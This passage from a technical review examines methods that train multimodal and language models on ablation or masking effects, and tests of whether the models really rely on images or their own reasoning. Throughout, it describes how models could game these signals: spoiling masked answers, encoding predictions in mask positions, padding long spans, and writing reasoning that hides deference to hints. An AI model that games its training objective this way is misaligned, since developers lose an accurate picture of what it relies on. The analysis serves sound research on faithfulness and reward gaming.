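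### Masks that give away the answer

A mask can also reveal what it covers. Suppose a picture shows three balls on a plain table and the question is how many there are. If the software blackens exactly the patches that contain balls, the model can still count three black shapes. Its answers with and without the mask are then nearly the same, so the divergence is close to zero, even though the model gets its unmasked answer entirely from the image. The penalty would apply as if the model had ignored the picture. The model could avoid it by miscounting the black shapes, which wouldn't make it better at counting balls.

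Masks that target important regions have this problem, but random masks don't, because the choice of patches doesn't depend on what the picture shows. When Wang and colleagues hid the most prominent patches, average accuracy was slightly lower than with random masks (48.42% against 49.26% for the smaller model, and 60.47% against 60.86% for the larger). They suspect that covering whole objects makes the model attend to every object instead of the most informative parts. The outlines of the hidden objects could also have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The boxes that *Faithful-MR1* hides could leak information in the same way. For example, the position of a black rectangle may be enough to answer whether the ball is to the left or right of the tree.

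The risk is greater when a network learns where to put the mask. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained one network to select a few words from a text, called a rationale, and another to make a prediction from those words alone. The rationale was meant to explain the prediction. But because the networks train together, they can develop a code. For example, the first network could classify a review and select its first word if the review is positive or its last word if it is negative. The second network could then predict the sentiment from the word's position alone.

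Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that several popular explanation methods allow this kind of encoding. For example, in a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit, a selector that keeps one pixel can choose among 784 positions, which can carry up to 9.6 bits of information. Identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3 bits, so the selector could assign a position to each digit and encode its prediction in the position of a single pixel, even a blank one. Jethani and colleagues detect such codes with a separate predictor that has not learned them, because it is trained on randomly selected parts of the input.

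In that setting, the code makes a small part of the input look sufficient. If a selector were trained together with a model to maximise an ablation effect, the model could instead learn to give a bad answer when it sees certain mask patterns. PAPO and VPPO avoid this by choosing their masks at random. CFPO is more exposed because it ablates the image information that the model attends to most. Training can change attention weights without changing what a model uses, as it did in the attention-penalty experiments, so a model trained with CFPO has some influence over its own mask.

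### What weighting leaves open

Weighting by the ablation effect removes the direct incentive to make the masked output worse, but the measured effect can still change which tokens training reinforces.

| Method | Direct pressure to enlarge the effect | Limit on the effect's influence |
|---|---|---|
| PAPO, masked output recomputed | Yes, in both states | None |
| PAPO, released default | Yes, in the full state | None under the published formula |
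| VPPO | No | Only 40% of tokens count |
| PGPO | No | Weights average 1 |
| Counterfactual importance weighting | No | Weights stay between 0.5 and 4 |

Khandoga and colleagues compute their masked passes without gradients. They also rescale the scores within each solution, which cancels any increase shared equally by all of them, so a model that became worse at handling every mask by the same amount would gain nothing.

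The advantages also limit gaming. Suppose a habit raises a token's weight from 0.5 to 4 and appears in two right and two wrong responses, with advantages of +1 and −1. The pushes cancel, so training neither reinforces nor discourages the habit, whereas PAPO's bonus would reinforce it in all four responses. If the habit appears in three right responses and two wrong ones, the net push is 4 at the higher weight instead of 0.5. Weighting therefore amplifies any association between the habit and correct answers, including one that arises by chance, but does not create one.

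Writing long spans is the most obvious candidate for such a habit. Khandoga and colleagues' scores rise with span length, and the model controls the length of its sentences and equations. Joining several calculations into one long chain could give that chain a higher score than the separate steps would have had. Chains of equations are longer than most other spans, so length could also partly explain why they are prominent among the highest-scoring spans.

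The distribution of weights suggests that length has a large effect. In Khandoga and colleagues' analysis, 21.8% of tokens had the maximum weight and 1.2% had the minimum. Rescaling normally gives each solution one span with the maximum weight and one with the minimum, so the highest-weighted span must usually be much longer than the lowest-weighted one, even allowing for the answer tokens included in the 21.8%.

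Their method doesn't rescale the weights to a fixed average either, so long high-scoring spans also make the whole update larger. The published shares of the gradient imply an average weight of roughly 2 to 2.5, compared with 1 for ordinary DAPO. Larger updates alone don't explain the method's gains. Random weights between 0.5 and 4, which average 2.25, did no better than DAPO on two of the three models and only 0.2 points better on the third. Khandoga and colleagues don't report whether spans grew longer during training, which would be a simple check for this kind of gaming.

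VPPO has a similar loophole because Huang and colleagues weight whole responses by how much they depend on the image. VPPO would reinforce a correct solution that names the colour of every line more than an equally correct one that mentions only the angle it needs. It would also discourage wrong solutions full of colours more strongly, so the habit of naming colours would spread only if it were more common in correct solutions. VPPO's token selection would add to the problem because the colour words would take up places among the 40% of tokens that training updates, possibly displacing tokens from the reasoning that produced the answer.

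## What models trained on these signals have learned

Training on an ablation effect might produce a model that reads photographs carefully, or one that has learned to fail when a photograph is damaged. Both would show a large effect, so telling them apart requires a different kind of test.

### What would count as evidence

The direct test of whether a model relies on a source is to change the information in that source, leave everything else alone, and check whether the model's output changes to match. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with pairs of plots. One question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point, which is at (−1, −1) in the first plot and (6, −1) in the second, so the right answer changes from −1 to 6. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that ignores the plot gives the same answer twice and fails the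 pair, even if one answer is right. Other pairs change the plot without changing the answer, to detect models that change their answer whenever the plot changes.

The question must also be unanswerable from the text alone, and the change must not have been used in training. Three invented models illustrate why all these conditions matter. Each names the city in a photograph and gives "Rome" a probability of 0.9 for an ordinary picture of the Colosseum. In their training data, the pictures of the Louvre happened to be darker.

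| What the model has learned | KL divergence under the training mask (nats) | Answer to a picture of the Louvre | Answer to the Colosseum at dusk |
|---|---|---|---|
| To recognise the building, and to be unsure without it | 0.37 | Paris | Rome |
| To say "Rome", except when it detects a mask | 3.82 | Rome | Rome |
| To judge by brightness | 1.76 | Paris | Paris |

The model that recognises the building has the smallest divergence. The third model's divergence is larger because the mask's black squares darken the picture, which makes the model more likely to answer "Paris". The third model also passes the Louvre test, and only the picture taken at dusk shows that it relies on darkness.

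Measuring the effect again with the training mask is therefore circular. Training increased that number, so a high value afterwards confirms that the optimisation worked but not how. Hiding the image is more informative when training never involved hidden images. Ye and colleagues rewarded their models only for correct answers in the right format. When they replaced the test plots with plain grey images, the trained models' accuracy at finding a described point fell to zero. Training had not rewarded the models for failing on grey images, so this is good evidence that they used the plots.

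### Gains learned without images

A model can use images at test time without having learned anything from them in training. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with ordinary GRPO on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems that is also one of PAPO's benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 23.8 percentage points from 17.5%. When they repeated the training with a grey image in place of every diagram, accuracy on the real diagrams still rose by 12.5 points. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training with grey images produced 78% of the gain from training with real diagrams. These improvements needed diagrams at test time, since no version of the 3-billion-parameter model gained more than 5 points without them.

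Better formatting doesn't explain the result, because training on grey images still produced about half the gain on questions for which the untrained model already gave a readable answer. Training on grey images even improved one part of reading a diagram. The share of paired plots on which the model correctly read a marked value both times rose by 13.8 points, compared with 14.3 for real images. On pairs that required locating a named point, the share it got right both times fell by 2.8 points with grey images.

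A model can get worse at locating points even when it trains on real diagrams and its scores rise. In two longer runs with real diagrams and a trainable vision encoder (the part of the model that processes the image), accuracy on Geometry3K rose from 17.5% to 43.6% in one run and 45.3% in the other, while the share of pairs of plots in which the model located a named point correctly in both fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

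PAPO and VPPO improve accuracy over other models that also trained with images, so training without images might not produce the same gains. But a higher benchmark score doesn't show whether better perception or better reasoning caused the improvement.

Ye and colleagues also show that a trained model can meet the standard. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model on plots whose questions described a point without naming it, such as "the point with the smallest y-coordinate". On new plots, more crowded than any in training, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training on grey images produced essentially none of this gain. The reward did not include an ablation effect, but the model had to use the image because the text didn't give the answer. When the researchers added captions that gave the answer, the gain after 30 steps fell from 32.3 points to 12.0.

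### PAPO's errors, noise and attention

Wang and colleagues' main evidence about perception is a hand audit of 200 wrong answers that a 3-billion-parameter GRPO model gave on four benchmarks. Misreadings of the image caused 67% of the errors. The rest were due to faulty reasoning, arithmetic mistakes, and final answers that contradicted the reasoning. After a similar audit of PAPO, they reported 30.5% fewer perception errors.

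People compared what the model wrote with an undamaged image, so this evidence is not circular. But it depends on their judgement, and the paper does not describe any step to keep them from knowing which model wrote each answer.

Wang and colleagues also followed 60 problems on which the GRPO model had misread the image. PAPO solved 41% of them, misread the image again in 24%, and made a different kind of error in 25% (the published shares add up to only 90%). The GRPO model would also have solved some of these problems on a second attempt, because the models sample their answers at random. If it solved such problems on three attempts out of ten, a second attempt would correct about 30% of its own failures. Running GRPO again on the same 60 problems would measure this, but the analysis gives only PAPO's results. The analysis also excludes any images that GRPO read correctly and PAPO misread,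 because it covers only GRPO's failures.

Results on tasks that require the image give mixed support for PAPO. On OCR-Bench-v2, which tests the reading of text in images, PAPO scored about one point higher than GRPO at both model sizes (27.2% against 26.3%, and 32.1% against 31.2%). The 7-billion-parameter model's gain over GRPO was much larger on the counting test, but it isn't clear evidence that the ablation term made the model attend more closely to the picture. Plain DAPO, which has no such term, scored slightly higher (90.1%) with the same base model, even though that run collapsed late in training. The case for PAPO is stronger at 3 billion parameters, where adding it to DAPO raised counting accuracy from 74.3% to 83.6%.

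The test with noise images covers the other half of the standard, whether a model ignores irrelevant information. PAPO models did about as well as GRPO models on text questions paired with random noise. This makes it unlikely that PAPO teaches a model to draw on any image it receives, but noise is easy to ignore. An ordinary photograph unrelated to the question, or a change to an irrelevant detail in a diagram, would be a harder test. Both GRPO and PAPO raised accuracy on the noise-image questions by 16 to 19 points over the untrained models, even though no image could help. This supports Ye and colleagues' finding about blind training.

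Wang and colleagues also compared attention maps from a few examples. The model trained with PAPO put more attention on the image than the one trained with GRPO, and within the image it attended more to prominent objects and less to empty areas. These examples may not be typical, and the experiments with forbidden words showed that attention weights are weak evidence of what a model relies on.

The numerical analysis compares only PAPO models trained with different masks. It reports attention entropy as a share of the maximum, so 1 means attention is spread evenly over the whole image. The averages lie between 0.93 and 0.95. For an image of 256 tokens, an even spread over about 194 of them would give 0.95. PAPO's attention is therefore broad on average, although individual heads could still focus narrowly.

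Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning also increased attention to images in four agent environments, so the effect is not specific to PAPO. Adding a fixed bias towards image tokens to the untrained model's attention was enough to recover part of the improvement in answering questions about what the model saw. The same intervention could test whether increased attention to images explains PAPO's gains.

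The most useful experiment missing from PAPO's published tests would be to replace an image with an undamaged one that has a different correct answer and check whether the model's answer changes to match. Ye and colleagues' paired plots could be used for this test, with GRPO as the comparison.

### What the weighting controls establish

Khandoga and colleagues tested whether their importance scores for written reasoning are informative. They also trained models with plain DAPO, with a random weight for each token, and with the scores reversed, so that the least important span got the highest weight. The table shows accuracy on the grade-school mathematics test, averaged over three seeds.

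| Model | Plain DAPO (%) | Weighted by importance (%) | Random weights (%) | Reversed weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.4 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.6 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 78.2 | 78.9 | 78.1 | 76.4 |

Weighting tokens by importance beat reversed weighting by 1.4 to 2.5 points on every model. Random weights did not help, so uneven weighting alone can't explain the gains. The scores must contain some information about which tokens are worth reinforcing.

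The controls don't establish what that something is. Span length alone could account for about 31% of the variation in scores, given the correlation between the two. Position also mattered, as masking a span in the middle third of a solution lowered the answer's log-probability by 270 nats on average, compared with 201 in the first third. A scheme that gave more weight to long spans, or to equations, would share much of this pattern without any masking. Training a model with such a scheme would show whether the ablation adds anything.

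Average scores for right and wrong solutions differ by only 6%, and Khandoga and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect how a solution is structured, whether or not it is correct. A measure of reliance should behave this way, because a wrong answer can depend on the calculations behind it just as much as a right answer does. But the scores would also be similar in both groups if they mostly reflected disruption from the padding tokens, so the result fits either explanation.

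In their data, distractors, the 481 spans whose removal made the answer more probable, were more common in correct solutions (about 4.9% of spans) than in incorrect ones (about 3.2%). They suggest instead that redundant text is associated with failure, because 76% of the distractors came from incorrect solutions. This overlooks the fact that incorrect solutions supplied 83% of all the spans they analysed.

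All the controls compare accuracy, so they can't show whether the trained models' answers depend more on their written reasoning. A model could improve at arithmetic during this training and still work out part of its answer without the steps it writes. A researcher could test for this by changing a number in one step, for example from 6 to 7, and checking whether the final answer changes accordingly.

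### Dependence on pixels nobody can see

A model that relies on a picture should give the same answer after a change too small for a person to notice. *PRPO* (Perception-Reinforced Policy Optimization) applied this test to the tokens that training methods such as VPPO select. It measured two divergences for every token that Qwen2.5-VL-7B generated on MathVerse, a benchmark of math problems with diagrams. Visual dependency, S, is how much the model's output diverges when the image is heavily masked. Visual inconsistency, S′, is how much it diverges when imperceptible noise is added to the pixels.

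Most tokens scored below 0.1 on both measures. A "substantial subset" of those with high visual dependency also had high inconsistency, although the paper gives no percentage. These unstable tokens were largely of the same types as the stable ones, including digits, the letters that label points, and terms such as "angle" and "triangle". Selecting tokens by type would therefore not remove them.

The likely reason is that a mask easily changes a prediction when the model is already undecided. If a blurred digit could be a 3 or an 8, almost any disturbance may change the prediction, so the ablation effect is large even though the model has extracted little from the image. The measurements come from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was not trained on this signal, so they show that some of the signal is unreliable before any training on it.

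PRPO gives each token the score

S · max( 0, 1 − S′ / (S + η) )

where η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When η is negligible, this is just S − S′, or zero if S′ is larger. A token with S = 2 scores 1.8 if imperceptible noise moves its prediction by 0.2 nats, and 0.5 if the noise moves it by 1.5. The subtraction resembles the control that Li and Subramani use for circuits, since it removes the part of the effect that an irrelevant disturbance would also cause.

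With the correction, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 62.5% accuracy, compared with 61.2% without it, a smaller gain than the finding might suggest. Either most unstable tokens do little harm in training, or pixel noise detects only some of the tokens that matter. *PRPO* compares the trained models by accuracy and doesn't report whether their predictions became less sensitive to noise, which would test what they learned more directly.

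### The record of training on explanations

Researchers tried to train models on measures of reliance long before PAPO. In "Right for the Right Reasons" (2017), Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez penalised a network's gradients in parts of the input that people considered irrelevant. They wanted to stop the network from reaching correct answers through accidental clues, such as the background of a photograph. Later methods, known as explanation regularisation, compare many kinds of explanation with human annotations and add the mismatch to the loss. Some of them improved accuracy on new kinds of data, which their developers attributed to greater reliance on the right evidence.

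Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested that explanation in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. They trained a transformer to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with a loss that rewarded it for emphasising the words that humans had marked as relevant. They then measured its reliance on those words with methods not used in training.

In the table, a score of 50 means marked words rank no higher than others, and 100 means every marked word ranks above every unmarked one. ALTI and DecompX, two methods that trace information through the whole network, were not training targets. The last column averages F1 scores on four other collections of reviews. "Forced" means training had to bring the explanation loss close to its lowest achievable value.

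| Explanation in the loss | Score on that explanation, before and after | ALTI | DecompX | F1 on other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.0 | 57.5 | 90.1 |
| Attention in the last layer | 35.6 to 78.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 91.0 |
| Attention combined across layers | 27.9 to 28.7 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 90.9 |
| Attention in the last layer, forced | 35.6 to 87.6 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 89.8 |
| Attention combined across layers, forced | 27.9 to 89.1 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 88.1 |
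| Gradient multiplied by input, forced | 50.7 to 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 82.0 |

The second row shows the circularity problem in a trained model. The measure used in training more than doubled, while DecompX hardly moved and ALTI rose only slightly. The emphasis on marked words had changed only in the last layer, so the model could keep using other words in the layers below. Someone who checked only last-layer attention would have concluded that training had worked.

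Accuracy on other reviews still rose by about a point. It rose almost as much in the third row, where even the trained measure barely changed, so greater reliance on the marked words can't explain the improvement. Ferreira and colleagues found that the extra loss mainly prevented some of the poor runs that lowered the average over 15 seeds.

In the last two rows, by contrast, forcing down a loss that covers the whole network increased reliance on the marked words by every measure, and accuracy fell both on the original task and on new reviews. People mark the words they find convincing, but other words may also help predict the verdict. These experiments used one model and one task, so the drop in accuracy may differ for other models and tasks.

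Moving information to a lower layer wouldn't evade an input mask, but a model can still change its response to the mask, so developers need a separate measure when training with input masks too.

### Constraining what a mask reveals

A 2026 method brings this line of research back to ablation. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, divide an image into 50 regions and search for the few that best support the model's prediction. For a set of regions S and the correct class y, they calculate

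F(S) = p(y | only S visible) + 1 − p(y | S hidden)

which is high when S is both sufficient and necessary. If the most influential region lies outside the object that annotators have outlined, its F is added to the loss. A second term penalises other influential regions outside the outline. Both apply only when the model is already confident and correct.

Here the penalty lowers an ablation effect, whereas PAPO raises one. A model can reduce F by relying less on the background, but also by getting worse at classifying images with only one region visible. Unlike PAPO's divergence, F can't exceed 2, which limits how much the model can gain by spoiling the masked output.

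Chen and colleagues checked the trained models with explanation methods that were not used in training. They trained ResNet-101, a convolutional network, on photographs from Saliency-Bench and recorded how often the most influential region overlapped the outlined object. The overlap rose from 40.3% to 46.0% by one independent method and from 37.9% to 48.9% by another. For CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 65.4%, but the independent measures barely changed, with one rising from 24.0% to 25.3% and the other falling from 33.5% to 32.9%. These results do not give good evidence that CLIP relied more on the objects.

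Much of the improvement may have come from the outlines themselves. A control used the same outlines only to replace image backgrounds at random during training, with no explanation loss. This raised ResNet-101 from 41.2% to 56.3%, slightly above the 55.9% reached by the new method and the 55.7% reached by the 2017 gradient penalty. Across both datasets and all three models, the new method averaged 68.6%, about one point better than either background control. The ablation signal may therefore add something, but most of the improvement on Saliency-Bench was possible without it.

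The new method had mixed effects on robustness to noise. On photographs with added noise, ResNet-101 scored 45.7% with the new method and 12.2% with ordinary training. CLIP lost 3.9 points to the noise with the new method and 0.8 with ordinary training, but was still slightly more accurate with the new method. These figures come from a single run of each model.

Accuracy and overlap also moved in opposite directions. On a second photograph dataset, an earlier method that suppresses evidence outside the outline raised a vision transformer's overlap from 87.0% to 91.0% while its accuracy fell from 79.1% to 70.1%. In a small experiment with a model that taps buttons on a phone screen, GRPO with a reward for hitting the target raised success from 84.6% to 87.7%, but the overlap between the influential region and the correct button fell from 81.5% to 76.9%. Chen and colleagues' method raised success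 to 89.2% and overlap to 86.2%. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 65 tasks, in which case their method succeeded on one more task than GRPO.

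## Whether a better counterfactual solves the problem

The table rates how fully each proposed repair fixes the three faults in training on ablation effects, which are unfamiliar masked states, spoiled masked answers, and redundancy that hides what the model relies on. The last two repairs do not measure an ablation effect.

| Repair | Unfamiliar masked states | Spoiled masked answers | Redundancy |
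|---|---|---|---|
| Training on masked inputs | Yes | Mostly | No, may add to it |
| Refitting the replacement value | Partly | Partly | No |
| Comparing a damaged image with a harmlessly altered one | Partly | Partly | No |
| Bounding the loss | No | Partly | No |
| Stopping the gradient through the masked pass | No | Partly | No |
| Editing a reasoning step | Mostly | No | No |
| Rewarding reasoning that predicts behaviour | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
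| Answering from the reasoning alone | Yes | Yes | Partly |

### Practice with masked inputs

The simplest way to make masked states familiar is to include them in ordinary training. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) did this with text classifiers in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. For each input in a batch, they added a copy that kept a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, and trained the model to give the copy the original label.

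They illustrate the need for this with a classifier trained on single words. Measuring a word's importance by masking it means comparing the model's answer for that word with its answer for a bare mask token. The model was never trained on the mask token, so its second answer depends on accidents such as the random starting parameters, and so does the measured importance.

The task loss gives the model a target for its answer on masked inputs. Suppose again that half the photographs show the Colosseum, half show the Louvre, and the mask hides everything. The loss is the negative log-probability of the right city. A model that splits its probability evenly has an average masked loss of 0.69 nats, the lowest possible. A model that always gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99 averages 2.31 nats, and one that writes something irrelevant, leaving 0.01 for each city, averages 4.61. *Explaining by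 Removing* (2020) gives the general result that a model trained with randomly missing features learns to approximate the average answer over everything the missing features could have been, given what is still visible. This holds only if the masks don't depend on the input.

The same target protects the masked answer against spoiling. In the example, moving the masked answer away from an even split raises the masked task loss and the KL divergence by the same amount. Always answering "Paris" adds 1.61 nats to both. Spoiling therefore raises the total loss if the masked task loss has a larger weight than the divergence, which PAPO weights at only 0.01 or 0.02. The two amounts match because the full-state answers name each city as often as it is correct. A poorly calibrated model could still gain a little from spoiling. The protection also assumes a true KL divergence. Under PAPO's published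 formula, extreme enough spoiling would lower the total loss at any weight if the masked output contributed to the gradient.

Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards would give the same reward on masked photographs to a model that guesses evenly between two answers and one that always says "Paris", because both are right half the time. Developers would have to add a loss on labelled answers to favour the even guesses, and the other tokens in a long response would still have no target.

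Hase and colleagues' models lost only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on average across six datasets, while accuracy on masked text rose by up to 22.9 points. The choice of replacement also hardly mattered anymore. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, masked half of each batch at random rates between 0% and 100%. Their models kept their accuracy on ordinary text but needed about twice as many passes through the training data. They also tested whether masking the most important words produced internal activations similar to those produced by random masking. This test can detect unfamiliar activations, but passing it doesn't prove that the activations are familiar.

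Measured effects are also smaller when a model has been trained on masked text. Hase and colleagues searched for the words whose removal most lowered a model's confidence. On four of the five datasets they tabulate, the drop was about a third smaller in models trained this way. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the drop was 47.8 points instead of 72.8. On the fifth dataset, SNLI, which uses pairs of short sentences, it hardly changed. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs had exaggerated the effects in ordinary models. However, part of the decrease may reflect a real change in the models, because training on masked text encourages redundancy, as dropout does.

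### Replacement values that keep up with the model

A developer can instead choose a less disruptive replacement without changing the model's training data. Resampled values are easy to keep current, since the software can take them from the latest version of the model. Optimal ablation constants are harder to keep current, because Li and Janson find each one by gradient descent on a fixed model. Once training changes the model, the old constant is no longer the least harmful one, and any extra harm it does is spoofing, which a masked-state penalty would reward.

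Refitting the constant after every update would make spoiling harder, since the model would have to respond badly to every possible constant instead of a known one, but the model could still do it. Suppose two attention heads both carry the name of the landmark, and later layers produce nonsense whenever the heads differ. The heads always match in the full state, so this doesn't affect ordinary use. But any constant written into one head will differ from the other on most prompts.

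Grant and colleagues' counterfactual latent loss pulls altered activations back towards natural ones. They apply it to interventions that swap part of an activation between two inputs. For example, if the swap should produce an activation that means "Paris" in an English sentence, their target is the average of natural activations that have both properties. The loss penalises the distance and the angle between the altered activation and this target.

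In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this loss a small weight brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without making the intervention less accurate. In an artificial task with ten classes, the distance between altered and natural activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007. Interventions fitted with the loss on one group of classes also worked better on another group.

All these experiments froze the model's parameters and trained only the intervention. If a developer used the loss to train the model too, training could reduce the distance by shrinking all the activations. The target can also be unnatural because, as in mean ablation, an average may be a value the component never takes. Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller divergence lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

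### One image that loses the information and one that keeps it

Rezaei, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *CPPO*, change the comparison for images. CPPO (Contrastive Perception Policy Optimization) makes two altered copies of each image. One loses most of its information, because the software either hides 80% of the patches or crops the image to 30% of its area. The other keeps the information but has slightly different colours, blur, rotation or perspective. If D₋ is the KL divergence between the model's outputs on the original and the damaged copy, and D₊ is the divergence for the harmless copy, the loss for a token is

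L = ln( 1 + exp( (D₊ − D₋) / 0.1 ) )

A token gets no credit if its prediction changes equally with both copies, because L is then 0.69 however large the change is. This deals with predictions that any disturbance would change, the problem *PRPO* found in tokens with high visual dependency. Using two kinds of damage also gives a model less of a cue that a picture has been altered, because a cropped picture has no grid of black squares and can look like an ordinary close-up.

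The model also has little to gain under this loss from spoiling its predictions for tokens that already depend on the image. In the Colosseum example, a model that is suitably unsure without the photograph has a D₋ of 0.37 nats. If the harmless copy changes nothing, L is 0.02, so even complete spoiling could lower L by only 0.02. But for a word already determined by the text, D₋ starts near zero, and spoiling the prediction can lower L by almost the full 0.69.

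CPPO limits this by applying the loss only to the half of tokens whose entropy rises most on the damaged copy, and only in responses with above-average rewards. The entropy rule excludes masked answers that are confidently wrong, because their entropy is low, but it can select answers that spread probability over irrelevant words.

The team compared CPPO with GRPO and PAPO on seven benchmarks, using Qwen2.5-VL models trained on ViRL39K.

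| Model size | GRPO (%) | PAPO (%) | CPPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 37.8 | 38.1 | 40.0 |
| 7 billion parameters | 46.7 | 46.8 | 48.2 |

CPPO took 39% longer to train than GRPO at the smaller size. Doubling GRPO's usual training time raised its average on four of the benchmarks from 38.7% to 39.5%, still below CPPO's 40.5%.

A smaller experiment on geometry problems suggests that the paired images were not the main cause of the improvement. GRPO averaged 34.7% accuracy, and adding the paired loss to every token raised this to 35.0%. Restricting the loss to the selected tokens raised it to 36.6%, and restricting it further to successful responses raised it to 38.6%. Most of the gain appeared when Rezaei and colleagues limited where the loss applied, but they added the parts in only one order, so the separate contributions are uncertain. They measured only accuracy, so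 the tests don't show whether the model relies more on images.

### Bounds, margins and stopped gradients

A bounded divergence removes the unlimited reward for spoiling. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M)

It can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The table gives both divergences when the full-state probability of "Rome" is 0.9.

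| Masked probability of "Rome" | KL divergence (nats) | Jensen–Shannon divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 3.82 | 0.50 |

Spoiling the masked answer still increases the Jensen–Shannon divergence fivefold. Because the divergence is bounded, making an already bad masked answer worse earns little extra reward, so a runaway collapse is less likely. But the loss is still lower when the masked answer is wrong than when it is uncertain.

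A margin stops the reward once the divergence reaches a chosen value. With a margin of 0.37 nats, the model that is properly unsure without the photograph would gain no further reward by changing. But the right margin depends on the question. If the caption already gives the answer, removing the photograph should hardly change the model's output, and a margin of 0.37 would reward the model for making its answer worse without the photograph. Developers would need to know in advance how much each answer should depend on the image.

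Stopping the gradient through the masked pass, as PAPO's released code does by default, keeps the loss from directly lowering the masked answer's probability, but the loss can still lower it through the parameters that the two passes share. Suppose the logit of a word is b + w·t, where t is 1 for an intact image and −2 for a masked one. A gradient step to raise the intact-image logit alone increases b and w equally. If each rises by 0.1, the intact-image logit rises by 0.2 and the masked-image logit falls by 0.1, although no gradient went through the masked pass. The measured divergence is then larger, which makes the next update through the intact-image pass stronger.

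Such changes are side effects, so they should be weaker and less consistent than those from a direct gradient. A developer could prevent them by computing the masked output with a frozen copy of the model. But this would compare two different models, and the divergence would grow as the trained model changed for any reason.

### Changing a step instead of deleting it

For written reasoning, a developer can replace a step with a readable alternative instead of padding tokens. *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025) introduced counterfactual sensitivity regularisation (CSR), which changes an operator, such as a plus sign, in the reasoning and rewards the model if its answer changes. The loss has the same form as a masked-state penalty, with the edited reasoning in place of the masked state. A small editing model chooses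 the edits, and a checking program accepts an edit only if the original reasoning was valid and the edited version is not.

In one example from Akter and colleagues, Jessie has 20 dollars and spends 8. The edit changes "20 − 8 = 12" to "20 + 8 = 12". An ordinarily trained model still answers 12, and the CSR model answers 28. Akter and colleagues take the first answer as a sign that the model ignores its reasoning. But the edited line still gives 12, which is the correct answer, so the ordinary model may have read the line and disregarded the wrong sign. The CSR model follows the altered sign to a wrong answer. CSR training may therefore make a model worse at recovering from its own mistakes.

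The main measure is the share of correctly answered questions on which an invalid edit changes the answer. On GSM8K it rose from 22.4% to 85.1%, while accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.5%. Akter and colleagues also tested edits of kinds that training had not included:

| Edits in training | Edits in the test | Ordinary training (%) | CSR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic signs | Comparisons | 12.3 | 71.4 |
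| Arithmetic signs | "All" and "some" | 8.7 | 64.2 |
| Names and other entities | "Before" and "after" | 15.6 | 76.8 |
| Names and other entities | Causal connectives | 18.2 | 73.5 |

The model therefore learned more than a reaction to particular symbols. Its answers also became more stable under paraphrase, which suggests that it was not reacting to every change in wording. However, every test counts any new answer as a success, even if it does not follow from the edited step. A model that recognised broken reasoning and then wrote a random number would score perfectly, and could still give stable answers under paraphrase. Checking how often the new answer is the one the edit implies, such as 28, would distinguish that model from one that reasons from the edited step.

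Akter and colleagues accept that models can game simple edits. With a fixed set of operator swaps, sensitivity reached only 71.3%. They describe the version with the learned editor as highly resistant to gaming, but their tables support this only with its higher sensitivity, which gaming could also produce. Some of their tables also disagree. For the same efficient version of the method, sensitivity on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several documents, is 84.6% in one table and 80.5% in another.

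Replacing the KL divergence in the loss with the Jensen–Shannon divergence gave a similar sensitivity on GSM8K (83.7%), so using a bounded divergence loses little sensitivity here. Training the model to be as uncertain as possible after an edit lowered accuracy more. The paper states that training does not need to store activations from the edited pass. If this means that no gradient passes through it, the large change in the edited answers must have come through shared parameters, and stopping the gradient would be a weak safeguard.

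Redundancy remains a problem. When a GSM8K solution contained more than one valid route to the answer, an edit changed the CSR model's answer in only 52.1% of cases, compared with 89.2% when the edited operation mattered to the answer. Editing two operations at once raised overall sensitivity from 82.3% to 85.1%.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts behaviour

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) compares two ordinary prompts. One might include the hint "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and the other omit it. The model answers both. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning from the first prompt and predicts the answer to the second. Training reinforces reasoning that makes the prediction correct. When the reasoning misleads the simulator, the model rewrites it until the prediction succeeds, then trains on the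 rewritten version.

This method trains a model to report the inputs it relies on, without changing its reliance on them. A trained model may still defer to the professor, but it should say so. There is no masked state for the model to degrade, and it isn't penalized when inputs are redundant. If a photograph and a caption each give the answer, the model can earn the full reward by saying that it would have given the same answer without the photograph.

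With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on SNLI, before training the simulator detected 12% of the answers that a hint had changed, and after training it detected 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Hase and Potts kept six kinds of hint out of training. On those, a score combining detections and false alarms rose from 35% to 70% for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. For hints against an answer, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, the score rose only from 53% to 57%.

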